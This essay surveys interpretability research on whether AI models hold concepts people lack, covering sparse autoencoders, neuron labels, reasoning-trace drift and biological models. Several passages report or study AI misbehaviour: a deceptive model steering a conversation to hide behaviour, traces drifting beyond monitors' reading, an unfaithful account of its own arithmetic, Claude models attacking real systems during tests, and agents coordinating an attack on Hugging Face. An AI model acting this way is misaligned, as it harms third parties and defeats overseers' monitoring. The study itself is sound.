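If a model has a concept that people lack, it might explain the concept in conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjust them over many turns. The user would gradually learn how the model works and what to expect from it. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers examine the network's internals themselves.

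One of their imagined examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. Such a tutor might have helped the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts, since they had no way to ask questions. But it would have to connect its words to the network's actual reasons for a move, or its explanations might be as baseless as Gemma's Ancient Greek.

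Such teaching would also be hard to evaluate because each learner's replies shape the rest of the lesson. Two people may receive quite different explanations of the same concept, and researchers cannot easily repeat a lesson under controlled conditions. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of learners in some tests, while still measuring whether people do better at a real task. They also suggest that the model write a summary at the end so that others can examine and criticise what it taught.

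The proposal depends on the model's cooperation, and Kim and colleagues concede that it may not be the right tool for a model that deceives successfully. A conversation can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer it to keep such behaviour hidden. They therefore consider inspective methods better for high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.

They still see some use for conversation in those cases. Researchers could question a model while changing its internal activations, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and look for contradictions between its explanations and the effects they observe. A contradiction would be informative, but an honest model could also produce one by describing its own workings badly, and a model whose explanations are consistent could still be dishonest.

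### Ordinary words in unusual senses

A model's use of words can also change without anyone intending it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read these reasoning traces to check for bad intentions. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how the language of the traces departs from normal human usage. In one example, a small model working on a maths problem treats the price of a dog as the price of grooming it. A more extreme example, from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" that seem to mean nothing.

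Sullivan and Koller attribute this drift to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the wording of the trace. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts, and prove that this training sets no upper limit on it. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it will happen. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does set a limit.

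They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to choose between readable traces and performance. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because their measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the trace. Suppose human writing gives a wrong answer to some problem 10% of the time. As training pushes the model's probability of that answer towards zero, the measured drift grows without limit, even if every trace is in perfect English.

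Sullivan and Koller recognise that the answers alone can produce this drift. They reply that, on tasks people struggle to solve, a typical human trace leads to a wrong answer. If a model wrote such a trace and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer have their usual meaning. That is true, but the theorem does not rule out that a model could also learn to write the correct traces that people rarely produce.

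Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained three models of 1–1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, running reinforcement learning five times and imitation five times for each model. Other models then read part of a trace, without the problem, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so the researchers conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. That fits the results, but one exception among three models is little evidence for a general rule.

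Llama and Gemma models trained in separate runs of reinforcement learning also had more trouble reading each other's traces than models trained by imitation did. The drift seems to differ from run to run, so a person who had learned one model's habits might have to start again with the next. But the readers in all these tests were small language models, and a trace that confuses them might be clear to a person.

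An odd word in a trace may stand for a machine-only concept, but it may also be an unusual name for a familiar idea, as "lack" was for brevity, or have no function. Plug-in evaluation could help separate these cases. Researchers could replace the word with a plain paraphrase and let the model continue. If the model solved just as many problems, they would also have to try a meaningless substitute to check that the original word had mattered. If it solved fewer with the paraphrase, the paraphrase might have missed part of the meaning, or the model might reason worse in a style it had not learned.

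## Judging whether a human description of a machine concept is right

Researchers can test a paraphrase of an odd word in a reasoning trace by replacing the word with it, but most of what a language model computes never becomes a word. To describe the rest, researchers usually break the model's activations into thousands of parts, have another model write a short label for each part, and test how well the labels predict the parts' activity. A wrong label is easy to miss, because almost anyone who sees ten sentences about bridges that activate a part will believe that the part represents bridges.

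### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Neurons, the single units whose outputs make up a layer's activations, are the obvious parts to label, but early researchers found that many respond to seemingly unrelated things. They called these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

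Two activations can hold three concepts, for example, if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Neither activation stands for B alone, but anyone who knows the three directions can tell which concept is present. This works only when few concepts are present at once. If all three are equally strong, they add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

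A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It is a second network with two steps. The encoder turns the activations **z** into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, …, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction **d**ᵢ, which has a fixed length, and adds up the results to rebuild **z**. In a common version, training minimises

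‖**z** − (*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …)‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. This method doesn't need a list of concepts, or even the chosen and rejected lines of play that the chess method needed.

The penalty can also create features that the network does not have. In the example, B and C add up to (−1, 0). Rebuilding this sum from B and C takes a total strength of 2, but a fourth feature pointing along (−1, 0) would need a strength of only 1. If B and C often occur together, training will favour the extra feature, whether or not the network uses the combination as a single feature.

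### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the network and find the passages that activate the feature most. A person or, more often, a language model reads these passages and describes what they have in common. A judge model is then given only the description and new passages. In a detection test, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In a simulation test, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at each word, and researchers compare its predictions with the actual activations.

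An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of passages. Suppose the ten passages that activate a feature most are all about bridges, so the labelling model writes "bridges". The researchers then check 1,000 new passages:

| Strength of the feature | Average strength | Passages | About bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 30 | 15 |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 2 | 160 | 16 |
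| 0 | 0 | 800 | 8 |

If the test compares the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly with ten random inactive ones, the label will be right about 99.5% of the time. Over all 1,000 passages it is right 83.3% of the time, but answering "inactive" every time would be right 80% of the time. Only 41 of the 200 passages that activate the feature, or about 21%, are about bridges. Weighting the passages by activation strength raises that share to 36%.

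The other 159 passages might concern ferries, tunnels and telephone calls between relatives, in which case "things that connect what is apart" would be a better label, or they might have nothing in common. Nobody can tell from the top ten, so a careful labeller has to sample passages from every level of strength.

A label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active still describes only the feature's inputs. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to change its activity. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) recounts that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic artificially boosted a feature they had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, their model Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was. This effect on Claude's answers supports the label, although boosting a feature far beyond its normal range may not show what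 it does when it is weakly active.

### Faults in labels and features

Labels can be too broad or too narrow. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of the insides of language models, lists two machine-written labels for one autoencoder feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. One label is for names containing "Cow" and the other is for the name "Cowart". Testing the feature on a few sentences about people called Cowan and Cowell would help show which label is right. For a neuron in the same model, Neuronpedia has one label about names of people and places and another about a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. The site shows no score for either label, so a visitor cannot tell which is better.

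A label based on inputs can also miss what a neuron does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John". It does so in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron an arbitrary mixture of computer security and religion, although it has much the same effect in both cases.

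The features themselves can also be at fault. A larger autoencoder can split one feature of a smaller one into several, and there may be no correct size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the directions an ordinary one had found. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So whether the network has a concept of Einstein or combines several broader ones depends partly on the tool used to examine it.

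The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers it starts training with. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) varied only these numbers. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. A feature that appears in one run and not in the next may still track something real, but the features from a single run are clearly not a complete list of the network's concepts.

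High scores do not prove that a network learned anything. Autoencoders can produce features from transformers with random weights that score about as well as features from trained ones, possibly because text already has structure that even a random network largely preserves. For instance, a feature that responds to one particular word requires no learned computation, because each word enters the network as a different list of numbers. A label for that feature can be accurate and score well without telling us anything about what the network learned in training.

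Finally, autoencoders leave some activity unexplained. The part of **z** that the decoder fails to rebuild is not just random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) reports that a linear function of the original activations can predict about half of this error, and that larger autoencoders have large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The error can also make the model's predictions worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024), replacing activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

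These faults have made some researchers doubt that the method is worth the effort. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a rap about interpretability research, complains that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science and that they fail to beat even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful for discovering new concepts, since AxBench tests known ones and discovery may have no simple baseline. But poor results on concepts that people can check are a reason to trust the method less when they can't check.

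### Unlabelled features

After labelling, some features have no good description, and some activity belongs to no feature at all. Some of this remainder, though not necessarily all of it, may be M − H, the concepts that machines have and people lack. To show why, a comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and comes across a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction has a precise meaning, but this researcher would not recognise it from a few examples. The commenter adds that people would not always recognise even each other's concepts on sight. Another post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues more generally that most of the basic variables a network is built from could fail to match concepts that people can interpret.

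The remainder could equally come from the tools. The autoencoder may have merged two concepts that often occur together, split one concept arbitrarily, or represented a curved pattern with straight directions. The labelling model may have had too few examples or too little background knowledge.

Several checks can help to separate these cases. Researchers can retrain the autoencoder with different starting weights and at different sizes. If a similar direction keeps appearing, chance did not produce it, although the sparsity penalty might produce the same artificial merger every time. Researchers can also run the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. A feature that appears there too probably reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Finally, they can test whether removing the feature changes the model's output more than removing a random direction of equal size.

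These checks don't require a label, but passing them doesn't show that people lack the concept. The teachability test from the chess work could help investigate that. Researchers could give one group of people the best available label and another group a few dozen passages marked with the feature's strength, then ask both groups to predict its strength in new passages. If only the group that studied the examples did well, the feature would have a meaning that the label failed to convey. If both groups did badly but a small network learned to predict the feature from the same examples, it would be a stronger candidate for a machine-only concept. If neither people nor the network could learn it from a reasonable number of examples, the feature would more likely be an artefact.

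Experts from other fields should also see the candidates. In the entropy example, a physicist could supply the word within minutes, showing that humans already have a concept that had seemed unique to the machine.

### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that the remainder is much smaller than the field had believed and that neurons themselves are a good place to look for meaning. He was withdrawing a conclusion he had helped establish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found what became the standard illustration of superposition, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

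Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news site Head Topics, says that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Both descriptions can therefore be true, but only the V-shape description predicts that the neuron will respond to the corners of pool tables.

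Cammarata calls the process behind many such cases recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones during training. A language neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Following the neuron's development can explain a combination that would seem odd to someone who saw only the final neuron.

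Cammarata's figures suggest that far more neurons are interpretable than earlier work found. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, an automated project there rated about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, so a neuron whose output can be positive or negative has two.

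The standard for "one main meaning" is a more serious concern for the 70% figure than chance, because a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole rise must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The newsletter post *I Can See Everything* warns that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, and the two figures also come from different models.

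Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the chosen thresholds, particularly for weak activations. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, but its weaker ones include other voyages, steam engines and technology of that era. Whether this counts as one meaning is partly a matter of taste. Sometimes the tool was at fault. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often detects that the word "boat" comes next, which the tool could not show because it looked only at the preceding text.

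The extracts in *I Can See Everything* include a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on scrambled-looking web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr" when decoded. Another neuron tracks the righteous feeling that a cheap purchase has turned out better than the expensive alternative. English has no single word for this feeling, but a sentence can describe it. If most neurons are like this, their concepts are nameless only in the mildest sense, and a machine's vocabulary would be unfamiliar mainly in how it divides up experiences that people already have.

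A clever description can also make an arbitrary mixture look coherent. The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. An ingenious person could probably find several common factors in a list that long, so the explanation needs a test on new inputs. If the neuron represents Italian origin, an Italian coffee machine should activate it and a German sports car should not. Without such a test, the claim that a neuron has "one main meaning" may reflect the labeller's ingenuity.

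Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports his deeper worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

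The arithmetic supports Nanda's point. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and labels for single neurons do not describe what the pairs do together. Cammarata would presumably reply that each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours, since he recommends studying how neurons connect as well as labelling them. Those constraints make mistakes easier to find, but they cannot guarantee that the unchecked part of the model is harmless.

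### Tests of the neuron claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A neuron's strongest activations had most of the influence on later computation, and descriptions captured those activations best. This partly answers the problem in the bridge example, because a description that fails on weak activations may miss little of the neuron's effect.

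The descriptions did well in two further tests. In the first, a judge model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was the easier kind of comparison, since random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron. In the second, the researchers switched a neuron off, then added back the activity that the judge predicted from the description. In the range of strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. This test is more informative because it measures whether the description preserves what the model uses. The description missed the remaining 27%, either because its wording is imprecise or because part of what the neuron computes is hard to put into words.

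Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, support the claim with different evidence. They studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a single neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have unrelated meanings on different occasions, but the result suggests that the context usually determines which one applies.

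The size of the models remains a difficulty. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If one label in a hundred were wrong, the largest model would use nearly 2,900 mislabelled neurons to produce a single token. The post does not test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to examine that claim separately.

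The choice of texts also affects the result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces by another LessWrong user, testingthewaters, recalls that people wanted interpretability because models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations that nobody anticipated. A label that predicts a neuron's activity in ordinary text has not been tested in such situations, and a machine-only concept may be most active where ordinary text provides few examples.

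### A model's account of its own arithmetic

If outside descriptions are unreliable, one could ask the model for its own explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's explanation of how it did an addition with its internal computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which features led to the answer, 95.

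They found two parallel routes. One roughly estimates the sum as somewhere in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give the exact answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. An estimate of 88 to 97, for example, leaves only 95.

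When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The mismatch is not necessarily deception. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add by a separate process that did not require its method to match those explanations.

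Testing only the answers would not expose the mistake. In a plug-in evaluation, which replaces a concept with its description and compares the results, an instruction to carry the 1 would also produce 95. The researchers found the discrepancy by looking inside the model, and they supported their account by changing features and checking the effect on the output.

Their account also relies on labels, and one label turned out to cover more than it first seemed to. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contained no addition problem. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The arithmetic label still fits, but nobody would have found this use by testing the feature only on sums.

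People can understand both routes, since a person can estimate a sum and check its last digit. The study therefore gives no example of a machine-only concept. It does show that a fluent explanation in familiar terms can hide an unfamiliar method, even in primary-school arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to check.

### Translating activations into text

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) feed one model's activations into another and train the second to answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can then ask, for example, what the first model is about to do, without choosing a feature beforehand.

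Such a model can always produce a plausible answer, so its developers need to test it on cases where they know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on models that had gained hidden information through further training, such as a secret word that never appears in the text. Their system recovered information of this kind even though it had never trained on activations from such models. On four test tasks, its best versions matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals.

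These tests show that the answers can contain information from the activations, but not that an answer is right when nobody knows the secret. Training on questions with answers in human words also encourages the describing model to find a familiar concept whether or not one fits. If a model learned a new chess concept, the description might well be "a long-term sacrifice", and a reader couldn't tell from it that anything was missing.

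Natural language autoencoders could be used to check a description even when the correct one isn't known. One network describes a model's activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from those words alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description contains about the activations. Researchers can compare this with a reconstruction from a plain summary of the input to check whether the description adds anything about the model's processing.

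A description can produce a good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Two networks trained together might develop a private code in which an odd choice of word carries information, much as "lack" came to mean brevity for Gemma. Researchers can test for this by having a person paraphrase the description. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, some of the information was in the wording rather than in the meaning people would take from it.

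A poor reconstruction, like an unlabelled feature, is ambiguous. The activations may contain something no short text can express, or the describing network may just not be good enough. Longer descriptions and better networks would probably reduce the second kind of failure. Any errors that remained once neither helped further would be a reasonable place to look for machine-only concepts.

### Features that biology can check

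For language models, a person or another language model usually makes the final judgment on a label, and both depend on human words. Biology allows a more independent check. If a network trained on proteins or DNA learns a pattern that biologists have not described, measurements can show whether the pattern exists outside the network.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model that learned to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. It compared the resulting features with entries in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate the parts of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched known concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds another molecule. The features covered up to 143 concepts. Only 46 neurons in a layer matched any, covering 15 concepts. This counts against the view that neurons are the natural units in every network,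 but ESM-2 is small and old by current standards, and Cammarata's claim mainly concerns larger language models.

Simon and Zou also ran a control relevant to the problem of untrained networks, in which they scrambled ESM-2's weights. The autoencoder still found features for single amino acids, but none for the more complex biological concepts. The features that matched those concepts therefore depended on what the network had learned.

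Some disagreements between a feature and the Swiss-Prot database turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box, and it was strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such pattern. A second database, InterPro, did list it, which confirmed the feature's prediction, but for a concept that biologists had already named. For features with no match in Swiss-Prot, a language model wrote descriptions and predicted how strongly new proteins would activate the features. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, which is good evidence that many of the descriptions fit the network. To find out whether the features also correspond to anything important in a living cell, someone would have to alter the relevant part of a protein and measure what happens.

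Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. With Goodfire, they extracted features that match known parts of genomes, including the boundaries between sections that code for a protein and sections that the cell cuts out. The training data didn't mark these boundaries. The features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome.

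One Evo 2 feature responds to prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome, and also to spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of an immune defence. Under a narrow label such as "prophage", the responses to spacers would count as errors, but there is a good biological reason to group the two, since both are viral DNA. Outside knowledge improved the label here, much as the V shape improved on "cats and cars". But the researchers mostly started their search from categories that biologists already had. The published examples confirm that Evo 2 rediscovered known biology, but none is a feature without a known name that an experiment later confirmed.

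Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain diseases, comes closer to a discovery. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Prima Mente had trained the model on the fragments' sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on patterns in the fragments' lengths, which people had not previously used to detect Alzheimer's.

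They then built a simpler classifier from these patterns, and it generalised better to an independent group of patients than classifiers based on previously reported markers. This test matters more than any score for the label, because it shows whether the signal exists in people whose data played no part in finding it. It is the best outside confirmation among the three biological cases. However, laboratories have measured fragment length for years, and only its connection with the disease was new, as with the blood vessels in the retina. Fragment length can also vary with how quickly a laboratory processes a blood sample, so the finding would be more secure if it held in further groups where samples from sick and healthy people were handled in the same way.

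## Whether checks stated in human terms can catch failures built on machine-only concepts

Developers check AI models for failures that somebody has described in advance, such as lying, helping to make a weapon or resisting shutdown. If models also use concepts that nobody has described, a failure might depend on one of them. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Trained models use some concepts that people do not have.
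2. A harmful behaviour can depend on one of these concepts.
3. A check stated in human terms finds only what its wording covers.
4. Some harmful behaviours will therefore escape every such check.

The conclusion also assumes that a check has to describe the concept behind a failure. Inspectors who had never heard of bacteria could still have noticed that people fell ill after eating at a particular inn. How much the argument proves therefore depends on whether failures have some other part that people can describe and test for in time.

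### Xeno-representations

The fullest recent version of the argument comes from Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They call machine-only concepts xeno-representations.

The argument begins with a proof about counting. A property here means any set of a network's internal states, whether the set corresponds to something like "the network is processing a plural noun" or is an arbitrary scatter of states. Every description has a finite length, so all possible descriptions can be arranged in a single numbered list. A network with infinitely many possible states has too many properties for any such list, so some properties have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have only finitely many states, but the number of properties is still enormous. Ten activations that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties,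 or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

The proof is correct but reveals little about machine-only concepts, since it applies equally to a thermometer with a continuous scale. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained network uses. Any property that a network does use has a finite description, namely the network's weights and a procedure for reading off the property. That description might run to billions of numbers and mean nothing to anyone. The important question is whether some concepts lack a description short enough to understand, and a counting argument cannot answer it.

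Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers mostly find human concepts in networks because those are mostly what they look for. Probes need labelled examples, and methods that work without labels usually rely on a person to judge whether the results make sense. They call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has met any aliens in so large a universe. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the shortage of confirmed machine-only concepts as evidence against such concepts, though it isn't evidence that they exist.

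The closest the paper comes to a real case is a network that learned to place molecules on a map of odours. The same map predicts receptor, nerve and behavioural responses in distantly related animal species. Many languages have few words for smells, so the map may contain distinctions that nobody has named. But people can perceive many of those distinctions, so this is a mild case of machine-only concepts.

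The other examples are imaginary. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a chord sequence that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all of these, but the feature might track something more precise. Pierucci and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained models contain such representations.

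One proposal for answering this question is to search for structures that meet three conditions: researchers can find them again in many contexts, changing them has a reproducible effect on the model, and attempts to interpret them give weak or unstable results. Researchers would choose candidates on one set of data, test them on another and compare the effects with those of random changes. An unstable label is a sensible clue for choosing candidates, but it cannot confirm that a structure is a machine-only concept, because a poor labelling tool also produces unstable labels.

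The proposal would let researchers locate, measure and suppress a structure before anyone knows what it means. This could be useful for safety, but to decide which structures to suppress, someone would still need to know which ones lead to harm, and that requires a description of the harm.

### From an unnamed concept to a harmful act

Pierucci and colleagues argue that words such as "deceptive" and "power-seeking" describe what a model does but may not match what causes it to act. An internal variable that determines the model's next action might combine the degree of oversight, the available tools and the model's uncertainty in a way that no psychological term covers. They want to keep the familiar tests and also search for such variables.

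The sources give no case in which a harmful act depended on a machine-only concept. They do discuss incidents from 2026 in which Claude models reached other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone.

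Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that a machine-only concept caused these incidents. The incidents show that investigators can be unsure why a model acted, even when it explains itself in plain English. But investigators do not always need to know why. In these incidents, it was clear that the models had attacked real systems, whatever the models represented about those systems.

The paper also suggests that training agents to cooperate could produce machine-only concepts. In experiments it cites, agents that began with ordinary language drifted away from it when their only reward was success at a task. Agents trained together might develop signals suited to each other, along with matching internal distinctions. A person reading the messages could then misjudge how they affect the agent that receives them.

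A harmful act could plausibly depend on a machine-only concept, but nobody has documented an example. The best-known case of agents coordinating gives little support for the idea so far. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The obstacle to reconstructing the events, according to Pierucci and colleagues, was the amount of text.

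### Whether machines and people will share concepts

The sceptical argument would fail at its first step if machines and people ended up with the same concepts. Hewitt and colleagues call the view that this will happen "automatic convergence". Its supporters note that in a few years language models went from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing useful emails and code. They argue that the overlap between human and machine concepts grew along with these abilities, so larger models should eventually have the same concepts as people.

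Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman machines to widen the gap again, because people do not know how to do things beyond their abilities. But people can have the concept of something without knowing how to do it. They understand what searching a million chess positions a second involves, for example, even though they cannot do it.

Two hypotheses give reasons to expect convergence. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world's structure makes some summaries of it more useful than others. From across a room, a gas's temperature and pressure matter, but the positions of its individual molecules hardly matter, so very different learners should all find temperature and pressure useful. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they become more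 capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

Researchers test the Platonic hypothesis by comparing how networks arrange the same items. For example, they could run 1,000 pictures through an image network and the pictures' captions through a language model. For each item, they would find the ten nearest neighbours in each network's activations and calculate

overlap = (neighbours that both networks share) / 10.

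Chance would give about 0.01. More capable networks tend to share more neighbours, which supports the hypothesis. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including distances between items that are far apart.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that such scores can rise just because networks become wider or deeper. When the paper corrected for this by comparing the real scores with scores from shuffled data, the apparent convergence of the whole arrangement largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, uses this result to argue that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation, which becomes easier to find as networks grow.

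In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction. They show that applying it to the highest score among many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

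Even complete agreement among networks would not show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could settle on the same distinction even if humans have no concept for it. Networks that learn from human writing and photographs may also resemble each other partly because people produced the data. These scores are averages over ordinary items, so networks could score high and still make a few strange distinctions. The sceptic's argument requires only one that leads to harm. The dispute affects how many machine-only concepts we should expect, but resolving it would not rule them out.

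### Mechanism, trigger and outcome

A failure has a mechanism inside the model, a trigger in the input, and an outcome in the world. A check can be stated in terms of any of these.

| Part of the failure | Example of a check | What people have to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A probe for deception in the activations | Which concept leads to the harm |
| Trigger | A filter on requests or training data | Which inputs cause the harm |
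| Outcome | A count of collisions in a driving simulator | What the harm looks like |

Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late on roads with a certain texture that nobody can describe. Engineers cannot train a probe for the texture or search their road images for it, but they can count collisions. A check finds only what its wording covers, but with a check for collisions, the engineers will notice them whatever caused the late braking.

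Checks stated in human terms are better suited to outcomes than to a machine's internal concepts, because what counts as harm depends on what people care about. An injury or a theft matters because of its effect on somebody, whereas a machine's internal distinctions only have to help it do its task. People are therefore more likely to have words for a harm than for its cause inside the machine.

### A preference carried by numbers

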